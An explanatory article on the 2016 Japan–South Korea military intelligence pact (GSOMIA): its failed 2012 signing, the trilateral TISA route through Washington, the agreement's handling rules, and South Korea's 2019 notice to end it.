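# The 2019 Japan–Korea GSOMIA crisis and the fragility of intelligence pacts between middle powers

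## Japan, South Korea and the sharing of military secrets

The General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA) is a pact of 23 November 2016 between Japan and South Korea on how each government protects the military secrets it receives from the other. On 22 August 2019 South Korea announced that it would end the pact. Kim (2019), in *South Korea cancels Japan intelligence-sharing deal amid trade dispute*, reported that Seoul blamed Japan's recent downgrade of South Korea's trade status, which it said had caused a "grave" change in security cooperation. The trade measures arose from a dispute over Japanese companies' use of Korean forced labour during the Second World War. On 22 November, six hours before the pact would have expired, South Korea decided to stay in, but it kept the right to leave at any time, according to NPR's *South Korea says it won't pull out of Japan intel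 sharing pact* (2019). The pact continued on those terms until South Korea restored it in full on 21 March 2023, five days after a summit in Tokyo between President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. The South Korean foreign ministry gave North Korea's growing nuclear and missile threat as the reason (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

### Why governments sign before they share

Intelligence usually reveals something about how its owner obtained it. The transcript of a phone call can reveal which line was tapped, and a report of what a general said to four colleagues narrows the search for the informer to those four people. The government that supplies such material, which these agreements call the "originating party", therefore risks more than the contents. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman 2025), which draws on more than 35 interviews with officials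 and experts, describes the stakes as the lives of sources and the value of technical systems that cost billions of dollars.

When intelligence services share secrets, they limit the potential damage partly by disguising their sources. *Making International Intelligence Cooperation Accountable* (2015), a guide by Hans Born, Ian Leigh and Aidan Wills for DCAF, a Geneva centre on the governance of security services, explains that services very rarely share raw reports from human sources. Even a close partner may learn only that a source is "regular and reliable" or "new source on trial". Services share broad assessments of another country's intentions more readily, because these seldom reveal a source. Tactical details (who, where and when) are the most sensitive, and services tend to share them with one partner at a time.

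Disguise does not help much once the recipient loses control of the material. A foreign spy inside the recipient's ministry may copy it, or a politician may let it slip. Byman's examples come from the United States, the best-resourced recipient of all. In 2017 American media published sensitive British intelligence, and President Trump disclosed Israeli information about Syria. These leaks angered Britain and Israel, but cooperation recovered after almost all the leaks that Byman reviews.

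The usual answer to this danger is the third-party rule, which bars a recipient from passing information to another country without the originating party's approval. The 2016 agreement requires that approval in writing. If Tokyo gives Seoul a photograph of a North Korean launch site, Seoul cannot show it to Washington until Tokyo agrees. The supplier can waive the restriction case by case. Intelligence services often treat their own parliament's oversight committee as a third party too, which is why DCAF describes the rule as arguably the greatest threat to accountability in this field.

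Compliance rests mainly on self-interest. Born, Leigh and Wills compare intelligence cooperation to a marketplace in which services barter information, equipment, training and diplomatic support, usually with long-term benefits in mind. A service that passes on a partner's secrets can expect to receive fewer. One government made this point to the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, arguing that states might refuse to transfer any information without an assurance that the recipient will respect the third-party rule.

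A general security agreement puts the rule in writing and adds duties for handling secrets. Typically each government promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as the other does, to use them only for the purpose for which it received them, to give access only to cleared officials who need them for their work, and to report any loss. Signing one agreement in advance saves governments from negotiating these terms for every arms sale or exchange of files, which matters most in a crisis, when they have no time to compare rules. Signing also shows that a partner intends to protect secrets, and American officials check whether it can do so by visiting its facilities and using their own intelligence assessments.

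The pact between Japan and South Korea does not oblige either government to share intelligence. Its text, in the *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governs the handling of secrets after one side has decided to send them. A similar pact between Washington and Manila also commits neither country to provide information, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld. Two governments can keep such an agreement in force for years and exchange nothing. Its practical value depends on how much they choose to send, though its political value can be quite different.

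### Two alliances and a missing third

The United States has separate defence treaties with Japan and South Korea. Snyder, in *Why the Japan-South Korea Dispute Just Got Worse*, a 2019 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls these treaties the backbone of the American-led security order in Northeast Asia. In 2019 Japan and South Korea together hosted about 80,000 American troops. The two countries have no defence treaty with each other, so neither owes the other a treaty duty to help defend it if North Korea attacks.

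Specialists call this layout "hub and spokes", with Washington at the hub, and intelligence long followed the same pattern. Before 2016, according to Byman, anything Japan knew that South Korea needed went through Washington first. The three governments formalized this practice in December 2014 in the Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement (TISA), under which Japan and South Korea pass secrets about North Korea to each other through the US Department of Defense. In *Why You Should Care Whether Japan and South Korea Keep Sharing Intel*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Zhao (2019) describes TISA as slower and more bureaucratic than GSOMIA, and says that sharing under it is voluntary and case by case. Sharing under GSOMIA is also voluntary, but GSOMIA added a direct route between the two countries.

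Receiving intelligence directly from Japan had some value for Seoul as a check on what the United States supplied. According to a 2016 study that Byman cites, 85 percent of South Korea's signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) and imagery intelligence on the North came from the United States. A country in that position can rarely check what its supplier tells it. South Korean analysts have suspected Washington of selecting intelligence to steer South Korean policy. Korean press reports allege that after a North Korean submarine landed commandos in the South in 1996, the United States held back details to avoid an escalation. Byman finds that this worry helped persuade South Korea to build up its own interception capability.

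Washington had its own reasons for wanting Japan and South Korea to share intelligence. Zhao writes that American officials had come to see the hub-and-spokes system of separate bilateral alliances as inadequate against North Korea's provocations and China's growing military power, and expected closer ties between the two allies to reduce the burden on the United States. The allies were warier. Byman observes that many countries would rather share intelligence with the United States than with their neighbours, and one South Korean official told him that Seoul is afraid of "all of the countries in the region".

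The political scientist Victor Cha calls the relationship between Japan and South Korea a quasi-alliance, meaning that the two countries have no alliance with each other but share the same great-power ally. The term is useful because it draws attention to that ally. How well the two countries get along depends partly on what each fears or expects from it.

Both countries are also middle powers, meaning states that have real economic or military weight but are not great powers. Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and Germany are others. The size of Japan's economy makes the label slightly awkward, but Japan, like South Korea, has no nuclear weapons and relies on the United States for protection against neighbours that do.

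### What each side can see of North Korea

Because of their locations, South Korea and Japan are suited to observing different parts of a missile's flight. South Korea is next to the launch sites, so its radars can detect a missile early in its climb. Japan is closer to where some of the missiles come down and, as Zhao explains, can collect better information on the later stages of the flight and on what happens after a warhead re-enters the atmosphere.

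The curvature of the Earth accounts for much of this. In The Japan Times' *Japan, U.S. and South Korea to share missile warning data*, the defence analyst Masashi Murano points out that Japan's radars, on land and on destroyers in the Sea of Japan, are highly capable but cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. For a radar at sea level, a target at distance *d* clears the horizon at a height of roughly *d*²/2*R*, where *R* is about 8,500 km (the Earth's radius, enlarged by a third because air bends radar waves downward). Pyongyang is some 700 km from the western end of Honshu, Japan's main island, so a radar there could not see a missile launched from Pyongyang until it reached about 29 km. A radar in Seoul, about 200 km away, could see it at a little over 2 km. By South Korea's estimate, one of the short-range missiles that North Korea fired in August 2019 peaked at around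 25 km, too low for a sea-level radar on Honshu to have seen. A ship can sail closer, and a radar on a mountain sees further, but the difference remains large. South Korea's radars have the same problem at the end of the flight, when a missile drops towards the sea hundreds of kilometres to the east.

Japan's other advantages are in equipment. The Asia Business Daily's *Will the Participation in the Japan Fleet Review Lead to GSOMIA Normalization?*, a 2022 South Korean report, rated Japan's satellites, ground radars, early-warning aircraft and Aegis destroyers (warships whose radars can track ballistic missiles) above South Korea's. Zhao adds that Japan has some of the best submarine-detection sensors in the region. These would matter a great deal if North Korea deployed nuclear missiles on submarines, which can launch from directions that north-facing radars do not cover. The satellite gap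 was widest during the crisis years. South Korea launched its first military reconnaissance satellite only in December 2023 and has added others since.

South Korea's contribution is less visible than Japan's satellites. It shares a language with the North, has taken in tens of thousands of defectors and can listen across the border at short range. Kim reported a general consensus in 2019 that Japan benefited from South Korean signal, voice and human intelligence, while South Korea needed what Japanese satellites and other high-tech systems collected. This seems slightly at odds with South Korea's heavy reliance on American signals intelligence. The most likely explanation is that South Korea's interception, though well short of America's, can still fill gaps for Japan, whose own signals intelligence Byman describes as weak.

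Japan and South Korea have good reason to share intelligence because their sensors complement each other, but this does not show how much they shared or how useful they found it. Zhao judged the arrangement "largely successful" and mentioned that the two countries had exchanged information about the 2019 missile tests. In a more cautious report, Kim called its effectiveness unclear. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by because the exchanges are secret.

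### Colonial rule and the 1965 settlement

Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and ruled it until 1945. During the Second World War, the Japanese authorities sent hundreds of thousands of Koreans to work in mines, shipyards and factories, many of them by force. The Japanese military also held Korean women, known as "comfort women", in sexual slavery, and their treatment became a subject of later disputes. Korea was divided after liberation, and Japan and South Korea did not establish diplomatic relations until 1965.

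Japan and South Korea signed the Treaty on Basic Relations in June 1965 to normalise relations, after almost fourteen years of on-and-off talks that Washington encouraged. South Korea's military-backed president, Park Chung-hee, wanted capital for industry. Japan wanted to settle claims from the colonial period without admitting that its rule had been unlawful. The negotiators got around the question of legality by declaring the annexation treaty of 1910, and the agreements before it, "already null and void". South Korea reads this to mean that the agreements never had any force, so all of colonial rule was illegal. Japan reads "already" to mean that they were valid at the time and lapsed later.

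In a companion agreement, Japan undertook to provide $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans over ten years, and the two governments declared the claims between their countries and their nationals "settled completely and finally". Tokyo holds that this covers all claims, including those of Korean conscript workers against Japanese companies. South Korea's Supreme Court adopted the opposing view in its forced-labour rulings of late 2018. It reasoned that colonial rule was illegal, and that the 1965 agreement settled ordinary financial claims between the two countries but not victims' claims to damages for forced labour under an unlawful occupation. The agreement does not mention responsibility for colonial rule, so neither side can settle the argument by citing a clause.

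Each government's own record complicates its case. In 1991 a senior Japanese foreign ministry official, Shunji Yanai, told parliament that the agreement had ended the two states' right to pursue their citizens' claims through diplomacy but had not extinguished individuals' claims under domestic law. A South Korean government committee concluded in 2005 that the $300 million had taken account of the suffering of forced labourers. Park's government had spent most of the Japanese money on roads, steel and other development, and had paid comparatively little to victims or their families. Many South Koreans therefore saw the agreement as a settlement that a military-backed government had made without consulting the victims, while many Japanese thought South Korea was reopening claims that Japan had already paid.

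The 1965 treaties also left the ownership of a group of islets unresolved. South Korea controls the islets, which it calls Dokdo, and Japan claims them as Takeshima. Such disputes affect military relations. The *2020 Defence White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense criticises Japanese politicians' statements about Dokdo, a low pass by a Japanese patrol aircraft near a South Korean ship in December 2018, and the export controls of July 2019, which it describes as a barrier to the defence relationship. Japan says the South Korean ship had aimed its fire-control radar at the aircraft.

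## The failed signing of 2012 and the route to the 2016 agreement

South Korea first suggested a pact on military secrets to Japan in 1989, according to the timeline in *What Goes Up, Must Come Down* (Kang and Bang, 2017). Talks became serious only after two North Korean attacks in 2010. In March the North sank the Cheonan, a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and in November it shelled Yeonpyeong Island, killing four people. The Japanese and South Korean defence ministers met in Seoul in January 2011 and agreed to work on GSOMIA and an Acquisition and Cross-Servicing Agreement (ACSA), as *Seoul, Tokyo agree to seek military pact* (Lee Tae-hoon, 2011) reported. Under the ACSA, the two militaries would supply each other with food, fuel and parts during peacekeeping, disaster relief and search-and-rescue drills. Japan and South Korea had signed no military agreement since colonial rule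 ended in 1945.

### How the first signing collapsed

In April 2012 North Korea launched a long-range rocket that blew up shortly after liftoff, and Japan failed to detect it. South Korean Aegis ships could have supplied the missing data. In *Washington Should Urge Greater South Korean–Japanese Military and Diplomatic Cooperation*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Klingner (2012) quotes a senior South Korean official as saying that Seoul then decided "to rush things". Officials from the two countries initialled the GSOMIA text the same month.

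The defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, planned to sign GSOMIA in Tokyo in May. He cancelled the trip after opposition legislators objected, and promised their floor leader that he would take the matter through the National Assembly without rushing, according to The Korea Times' *Defense chief shelves plan to visit Japan, cautious about military pact* (2012). The government put ACSA on hold at the same time. ACSA was probably harder to defend at home because, as Klingner notes, it would also have let Japan give logistical support during a crisis in Korea. The two governments left it aside when they returned to GSOMIA in 2016, and it did not come up again until 2026.

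A month later President Lee Myung-bak's government broke Kim's promise. On 26 June, while Lee was travelling in Latin America, the cabinet approved GSOMIA behind closed doors. A government investigation, summarised by UPI (2012), later found that officials had agreed with Tokyo to sign before the end of June and to announce the pact only afterwards. Japan was slow to accept the wording, and a legal review in Seoul also took time, so officials skipped the meeting of vice-ministers that normally examines such matters. They put the pact before the cabinet as an "impromptu item" to keep it confidential. The public and the National Assembly learned of it the day before the planned signing.

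The signing was set for four o'clock on Friday 29 June in Tokyo. Japan's cabinet approved the pact that day, and the Japanese foreign minister called it a "historic event". That afternoon, a diplomat at the South Korean embassy asked the Japanese foreign ministry to postpone the signing. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, who had told reporters in the morning that it would go ahead, then had to announce the delay, which he called regrettable and attributed to South Korea's "domestic situation" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2012).

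Opposition parties and civic groups protested once the cabinet's approval became known, but Lee's own party forced the postponement. The Saenuri Party asked the government to wait until the new National Assembly could discuss the pact. The assembly, elected in April, had not yet held a session, and the parties were still quarrelling over committee posts. Seoul announced the delay less than an hour before the ceremony, according to the Korea Times' *Korea postpones signing controversial military pact with Japan* (2012). A presidential election was six months away, and Klingner believes Saenuri wanted to distance itself from an unpopular president.

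The government then began to blame itself in public. *Foreign ministry hits Blue House over pact* (Lee Tae-hoon, 2012) reported a senior official's claim that the Blue House, the president's office, had overruled the foreign ministry's opposition to the closed-door approval. The official also alleged that American officials had demanded closer military cooperation between Seoul and Tokyo at talks in Washington that month. President Lee Myung-bak admitted a "procedural" flaw. The prime minister apologised within hours of the cancellation, and the foreign minister did so before a parliamentary committee on 11 July.

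Kim Tae-hyo, the presidential secretary for national security strategy and the pact's main advocate, resigned on 5 July. The foreign ministry's spokesman also resigned, and the ministry replaced the bureau director responsible, according to Tong Kim's *Setback for 'Pivot to Asia'* (2012). The opposition also moved to dismiss the prime minister, but the motion failed, according to Snyder's *An Eye to the Future of Japan-South Korea Relations*. On 10 August Lee became the first South Korean president to visit the disputed islets of Dokdo. Klingner sees the trip partly as a response to domestic criticism of Lee's earlier outreach to Tokyo. Japan recalled its ambassador, and the pact had no further chance of being signed under Lee.

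### Whether South Koreans objected to Japan or to the method

Karl Friedhoff and Kang Chungku of the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, concluded in a 2013 brief that the South Korean public had reacted against what looked like a backroom deal. Many observers instead blamed anti-Japanese feeling for the failure. The institute's July 2012 survey found 61 percent of South Koreans against the agreement and 23 percent in favour, though respondents split evenly, at 44 percent each, on whether it was necessary. Opinions of Japan only weakly predicted opposition to the pact, while opinions of President Lee predicted it much more strongly. By September 2013, with Lee out of office, 60 percent called the pact necessary, with support across parties and age groups.

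The finding is useful but a little less decisive than it looks, because the institute polled people just after the uproar, when opinions of the pact were hard to separate from opinions of the president. And if most respondents disliked Japan, small differences in how much they disliked it could not predict much, even if the dislike itself mattered. Lee had defended the pact by saying that South Korea had the same kind of agreement with 24 countries, including Russia, and would probably need one with China. Tong Kim replied that Korea's history with Japan makes any military deal between them political and emotional, however ordinary its terms. Few South Koreans heard much about those terms anyway. Klingner cites a Korea Broadcasting System analysis that found only 5 percent of media reports covered the agreement's contents.

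The pact also raised worries about China. Park Jie-won, the main opposition party's floor leader, urged Lee to scrap it because Beijing saw it as an attempt to encircle China, as Kang Hyun-kyung (2012) reported in *Lee lets go of top security assistant*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the pact "a threat to China" and wanted Beijing to press Seoul to abandon it.

### An arrangement that ran through Washington

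The next attempt avoided a direct commitment between Japan and South Korea. The *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement* of December 2014 (TISA) relies on a 1987 agreement between the United States and South Korea and a 2007 agreement between the United States and Japan. Each agreement already required its two parties to protect each other's secrets.

If South Korea's defence ministry wants to share its radar track of a North Korean missile with Japan, it gives the track to the US Department of Defense, which must protect it under the 1987 agreement. The department assigns the American classification that matches the Korean one, marks the material with it where practicable, and identifies the material as information for sharing under TISA. It then passes the track to Japan's defence ministry under the 2007 agreement. Japan must guard the material because of its promise to Washington,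 and has no direct obligation to South Korea. A Japanese satellite photograph would reach South Korea under the same two agreements in reverse order. The third-party restrictions in both agreements continue to apply.

The text has nine short paragraphs and commits the ministries to very little. It lists what they "intend" to do, and under one paragraph, the arrangement has no legally binding effect under international or domestic law. It covers only North Korea's nuclear and missile threats, which leaves out North Korean artillery and special forces as well as anything about China. Any of the three ministries can leave by notifying the others. They intend to give advance written notice, but the text sets no minimum period. Secrets already exchanged stay protected under the older agreements.

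Seoul could accept this because it avoided the two main sources of trouble in 2012. South Korea would give its secrets to the United States, as it had for decades, rather than directly to Japan, its former colonial ruler. Jun (2014), in *3-way intelligence sharing pact takes effect*, reported that the governments chose the indirect route to calm public resistance. They also promised to publish the full text, which partly addressed complaints about secrecy. The American deputy secretary signed on 23 December, his Japanese counterpart on the 26th and the South Korean vice-minister on the 29th, so Seoul did not have to hold a ceremony with a Japanese official. Civic groups still protested outside the defence ministry, and critics warned that the arrangement could draw South Korea into an American missile-defence system.

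A missile from North Korea can reach Japan in about ten minutes, but under TISA a third ministry had to receive, classify and mark each item of intelligence before passing it on. Klingner (2016), in *US Security Benefits When Japan, South Korea Share Intelligence*, judged that the arrangement did not allow effective real-time cooperation during an attack. He reports that staff in American command centres had to switch off live feeds from South Korean sensors when a Japanese officer walked in, and Japanese feeds when a South Korean officer did. Rodger Baker, an analyst at the intelligence firm Stratfor, told Miller (2016), for *Will South Korea-Japan Intelligence Deal Change Status Quo?*, that Washington had passed on only part of what it received. The ministries still used the route 17 times before GSOMIA, by Yang's count in *Military Information Exchange Between Korea and Japan via GSOMIA*.

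Kim and Nakamura (2020) add in *GSOMIA vs. TISA* that TISA protected secrets less well, because either ally could refuse a request if it feared a leak. This argument is weak, since GSOMIA does not oblige anyone to share either. The more important difference is that GSOMIA legally obliges Japan and South Korea to protect what they receive from each other, which may well matter to a ministry deciding whether to release its best material.

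### Four weeks in the autumn of 2016

Park Geun-hye, who succeeded Lee in 2013, had been her party's leading presidential hopeful when the first attempt failed. At first she kept her distance from Japan and sought closer ties with China, even attending a military parade in Beijing in 2015. Sangbo Park, writing for the Stimson Center in December 2016, traces the president's change of course to North Korea's resumption of nuclear tests and China's lukewarm attitude to sanctions. In December 2015 her government reached an agreement with Japan on the "comfort women". It was unpopular in South Korea but removed one obstacle to military talks.

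North Korea tested nuclear devices in January and September 2016 and made rapid progress with several missiles, including one launched from a submarine. Seoul's public position nevertheless changed slowly. In March a presidential adviser said that conditions would have to be right before South Korea could endorse GSOMIA. As late as 13 October the foreign minister told parliament that the government wanted broader consensus. On 27 October the defence ministry announced that talks would resume.

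Park had made her first public apology two days earlier. Prosecutors and reporters were uncovering how Choi Soon-sil, a friend with no official post, had used her influence over the president and received confidential state documents. *'Park ordered signing of Japan military deal'* (Kang Seung-woo, 2016) cites several sources who said that Park had personally ordered the talks. One said that she had refused a senior aide's advice to wait until the new American president took office in January. Another said that the defence ministry had wanted to win over the public and the National Assembly first. The Blue House denied this account and said that the National Security Council had made the decision after sufficient discussion.

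The negotiators met in Tokyo on 1 November, in Seoul on the 9th and in Tokyo again on the 14th, when they initialled the text. They moved quickly partly because their predecessors had finished a draft in 2012. This time the South Korean government also followed the formal approval process. Its legislation office cleared the agreement on 15 November, the vice-ministers took it up on the 17th, and the cabinet and the president approved it on the 22nd. Defence Minister Han Min-koo and the Japanese ambassador, Yasumasa Nagamine, signed it in Seoul the next day, 27 days after the announcement. The defence ministry kept photographers out of the room because, according to Nayoon Lee's commentary for the Korea Economic Institute of America, it feared pictures would give the wrong impression.

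Three opposition parties that together controlled the National Assembly had already agreed to seek Han's dismissal. Kang and Bang sort the objections into five: that Japan had not earned trust, that the pact would let Japanese troops into Korea, that Seoul was giving in to American pressure, that Park wanted to distract the public from the scandal, and that South Korea would lose more than it gained. They answer some of these well, noting that Japanese troops would still need Seoul's consent to enter and that each side could match what it gave to what it received. They find the charges of American pressure and of distraction harder to dismiss, though the evidence for pressure in 2016 is thin. The defence ministry said GSOMIA had not come up when the American and South Korean defence chiefs met on 20 October, and the Obama administration was about to leave office. If Kang's sources are right,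 Park moved faster than her staff thought American interests required.

A Gallup Korea poll found that close to 60 percent of respondents opposed the pact and about 30 percent supported it. The National Assembly impeached Park on 9 December. On 16 December, Japanese and South Korean defence officials met in Seoul and exchanged information on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, their first direct exchange under the pact, The Japan Times reported.

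### What the haste cost

Several writers warned at the time that a pact signed in this way would not be safe. Sangbo Park predicted that the next president would have to choose between keeping it and yielding to public sentiment. The mayor of Seoul had compared the pact to the 1905 treaty that took away Korea's control of its foreign affairs, and Moon Jae-in, a former leader of the Democratic Party who would become president in May 2017, had already called for a complete re-evaluation.

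Yet Moon's government kept the pact for more than two years and gave notice only after Japan had tightened its export controls, so the way the pact was signed cannot explain the timing of the notice. Waiting also might not have produced a better-supported agreement. Kang and Bang doubt that the two governments could have concluded GSOMIA at all if the scandal had not distracted the public, and Sangbo Park thought any such deal very unlikely under a progressive president. Nayoon Lee replies that South Korea could have managed with TISA until the turmoil passed. TISA was adequate for routine exchanges but much less so for a missile already in flight, though GSOMIA alone did not provide real-time warning data either.

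The better opportunity may have come in 2013, when Park's approval was near 70 percent and most South Koreans told pollsters the pact was necessary. A public campaign might still have failed, because in 2012 far more people had called the agreement necessary than had supported it. But an open debate would have given some opposition politicians a chance to commit to the pact, or at least to bargain over its terms. By November 2016 Park's approval was falling toward 5 percent, and nobody outside her camp had a reason to share responsibility for the pact. When Moon's government looked for a way to answer Japan in 2019, it could give up an agreement that its own party had opposed from the start.

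## What the 2016 agreement required and how much it was used

The 21-article agreement, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers any defence-related information that either side's designated agencies produce or hold and that needs protection for national security. The information can take any form, from a spoken briefing to a piece of equipment. This scope is much wider than TISA's. Japan and South Korea could use GSOMIA to share secrets about Chinese or Russian forces, and Zhao writes that Beijing has long worried that they do. The exchanges that officials have described publicly concerned North Korea.

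### How each side must handle the other's secrets

Article 4 matches the two countries' classification levels, so that an official in Seoul knows how closely to guard a document classified by Japan.

| Japan | South Korea | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Gokuhi or Tokutei Himitsu | Level II military secret | Secret |
| Hi | Level III military secret | Confidential |

The agreement's table of matching classifications does not include Level I, South Korea's top classification. The agreement covers only information that carries one of the listed markings, so it excludes Level I material. Seoul could still prepare a Level II version with the most sensitive details removed. The recipient stamps each item with the supplier's name and the recipient's matching classification. If a South Korean analyst copies a figure supplied by Japan into a longer assessment, the assessment must state that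 it contains Japanese information.

Article 6 sets the main limits. Under its third-party rule, the recipient needs the supplier's written approval before sharing information with foreign governments, companies or individuals. It needs the same approval to use the information for a new purpose. The recipient must also give the information protection "substantially equivalent" to the supplier's, and return or destroy it when it is no longer needed. The equivalence standard is fairly loose, since Japan and South Korea can keep different procedures and each has to do only what its own laws allow.

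Under Article 7, officials of any rank may see the other side's secrets only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work. A cleared general with no role in missile defence, for example, is not entitled to see a Japanese radar track. Before a handover, the receiving government must assure the supplier that the person collecting the material meets both conditions.

Articles 9 and 12 require secrets to be sent only from government to government, with the recipient becoming responsible for them on arrival. Paper documents must be sealed in two envelopes, with no sign of the classification on the outer one, and the recipient must sign and return a receipt. Electronic files need encryption suited to their classification, but the two governments did not agree on a common encryption system, and each approves its own computers.

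If the recipient loses shared information, or suspects that it has, Article 17 requires it to tell the supplier immediately, investigate, and report the results and the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat. The recipient therefore investigates itself. Article 18 partly offsets this by letting each side's security staff visit the other to see how it protects secrets. The visits require prior consultation and a venue both sides accept, so they are better suited to comparing procedures than to uncovering a leak the host wants to hide.

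### A Japanese radar track in Seoul

Suppose a Japanese destroyer tracks the last two minutes of a North Korean missile's flight. Japan's defence ministry classifies the tracking data as Hi and sends it to Seoul to help identify the missile. The South Korean ministry registers the data, stamps it as Level III information from Japan, and gives it to missile analysts with security clearance.

A ministry official then wants to show the track to an engineer at a South Korean company that builds missile-defence radars. The third-party rule does not apply because the company is not foreign. Article 16 allows Seoul to release the track to a contractor without asking Tokyo if it first makes sure that the company can protect the material and that the engineer has a clearance and needs the track for official work. Seoul must also inspect the company's premises at the start and periodically afterwards.

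The limit on purpose is harder to satisfy. Japan sent the track to help identify a missile. Using it to improve a South Korean radar is arguably a different purpose, which would require Tokyo's written approval. The agreement does not specify how broadly to interpret a purpose, so a cautious supplier would state it narrowly when sending the material. If the engineer worked for an American partner firm, Seoul would need Tokyo's approval whatever the purpose.

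The official would also like to send the track to Australia, which helps to monitor North Korea's evasion of sanctions. Seoul must ask Tokyo in writing, even though both countries are friendly with Australia. A summary would probably need approval too if it revealed what the track showed. The agreement sets no deadline for a reply, and Seoul cannot share the track if Tokyo refuses or does not answer.

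### No duty to share and no judge

If the official sent the track to Australia anyway, Japan would have little recourse. Seoul would have to report the disclosure to Japan and investigate it. Article 20 requires the two governments to settle disputes "only by consultation", and the agreement provides for no court, arbitrator, compensation or penalty. South Korea might prosecute the official under its own secrecy laws. Japan could complain, send less in future, or give notice that it was leaving the agreement.

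The agreement also gives neither side a right to demand information. Breaking Defense's *South Korea and Japan resume intel sharing agreement* (2023) describes the original terms as a trade of Japanese satellite imagery and electronic data for South Korean human intelligence. No article of the agreement mentions such a trade, though this may be a fair account of what the two sides expected to exchange.

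A dispute between the two militaries in early 2019 showed how little either government could require the other to share. South Korea denied that its destroyer, the Gwanggaeto the Great, had aimed its fire-control radar at a Japanese aircraft in December 2018. It asked for the radar frequencies the aircraft had recorded, which could have helped identify the radar. Kim Bo-eun (2019) reported in The Korea Times that Japan refused, citing confidentiality, and asked in turn for all of the destroyer's radar frequency data. Kim Jong-dae, a South Korean legislator and defence analyst, said that GSOMIA appeared useless if the two countries could not exchange even this information.

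His complaint is fair as a comment on trust, but the agreement could only have protected the data if Japan had chosen to share it. Even then, Seoul would have had to restrict the data to officials with security clearance, so it could not have published the frequencies to clear the ship's crew. Both governments were trying to win a public argument, so an agreement to keep shared information secret was not much help to them.

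### One chance a year to leave

Article 21 keeps GSOMIA in force for one year at a time. The agreement renews automatically each November unless either government gives written notice through diplomatic channels ninety days in advance, which in practice means by 24 August. A government that decides on 25 August to leave must wait almost fifteen months, until November of the following year. A dispute that comes to a head in midsummer, as the one over Japan's export controls did in 2019, therefore threatens the pact much more directly than one that starts in October.

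The one-year term is unusual for South Korea, whose other agreements of this kind run for five years or have no fixed term, according to Yang's *Korea-Japan Summit... Tense Anticipation Over GSOMIA Normalization*. The short term gives both governments a regular occasion to reconsider the agreement and critics in either country a date to organise around. The termination article does not specify whether a government can suspend or withdraw a notice once given, so South Korea's suspension of its notice in November 2019 depended on Japan's willingness to go along with it.

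Even after the agreement ends, both governments must keep protecting the secrets they received from each other according to its terms. A country that shared its best material in 2017 would therefore have kept legal protection for it if the agreement had ended in 2019, but would have had even less means of enforcing that protection.

### Counting the exchanges

South Korean officials have occasionally disclosed how often the two countries exchanged information. In November 2022 Yang reported figures for three periods and the number of North Korean tests in each. The rates in the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

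| Period | Exchanges | Months | North Korean tests | Exchanges per month | Exchanges per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TISA, December 2014 to November 2016 | 17 | 23 | 19 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| GSOMIA, November 2016 to October 2019 | 29 | 35 | 26 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| GSOMIA, May to November 2022 | 11 | 6.5 | more than 20 | 1.7 | less than 0.55 |

The third period covers the first six and a half months of Yoon's presidency, when South Korea's notice was still only suspended. Exchanges per month roughly doubled, although Yang concluded that they had become less frequent. They fell by about half relative to North Korea's activity, because the North was testing much faster than before. Japan and South Korea were therefore doing worse in 2022 if they meant to exchange information on every launch, but the monthly rate suggests that the channel had not fallen into disuse.

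The average for 2016 to 2019 also combines very different years. The two countries exchanged information only twice in 2018 and eight times in the first eight months of 2019, according to Aoki's 2021 paper for the Korea Economic Institute of America, *Takeaways from a Time of Increased Friction*. Subtracting these ten exchanges from Yang's total leaves 19 for December 2016 and all of 2017, or 17 if the total includes two that Aoki lists for October 2019. That is 1.3 to 1.5 a month. North Korea tested intensively in 2017 and paused its missile tests in 2018, when South Korea's defence ministry said there was little to share. The number of exchanges therefore mostly rose and fell with North Korea's missile testing. This makes 2017 a better comparison for 2022 than the average, and the monthly rate was only slightly higher in 2022.

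The rates per test are less reliable because the tests were not all counted the same way. Yang gives 17 missile tests for the TISA period. Aoki, using a database from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counts 38 missiles and a satellite launch in 2015 and 2016. Yang was presumably counting occasions on which North Korea fired one or more missiles. If each missile is counted separately, and the satellite launch and the two nuclear tests are included, the TISA rate drops from 0.9 to about 0.4. For 2022 Yang counts "provocations", which may include artillery fire and other acts on which Japan had nothing to add. Exchanges per test probably did fall, given how many missiles North Korea fired that year, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

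No public figures cover the period from November 2019 to May 2022. In August 2020 the chairman of the National Assembly's defence committee said that exchanges were continuing but that the defence ministry could not disclose the number (Yang, *Defense Committee Chairman Min Hong-cheol*). The Korea Times' *Defense minister reiterates need for 'normalization' of intel-sharing pact with Japan* (2022) noted a general belief that the two countries were underusing the pact. Officials have also not explained what counts as one exchange, which could be a single estimate of where a missile landed or a long technical file.

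### Speed, directness and symbolism

Critics of GSOMIA could point out that the two countries had used TISA almost as often. According to Kim and Nakamura, South Koreans who supported leaving in 2019 argued that TISA carried information of the same classification, and some thought GSOMIA favoured Japan by giving it easier access to South Korea's early detection of launches. Some Japanese experts doubted that Japan, with seven intelligence satellites, six destroyers equipped for missile defence and four ground-based radars, needed help from a country with far less equipment.

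Supporters replied that GSOMIA was faster and more direct. Cha, in *The Meaning of GSOMIA Termination*, credited it with "more seamless" sharing between the two allies and the United States. Both countries' navies have Aegis destroyers, but a South Korean destroyer could send targeting data to an American ship and not to a Japanese one, because Japanese ships do not use the encryption system that South Korean and American ships share. In a 2019 Defense News commentary, *South Korea's missile detection failure shows need for cooperation with Japan*, Mathew Ha, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, called GSOMIA a workaround because the governments could pass on missile information that the ships could not.

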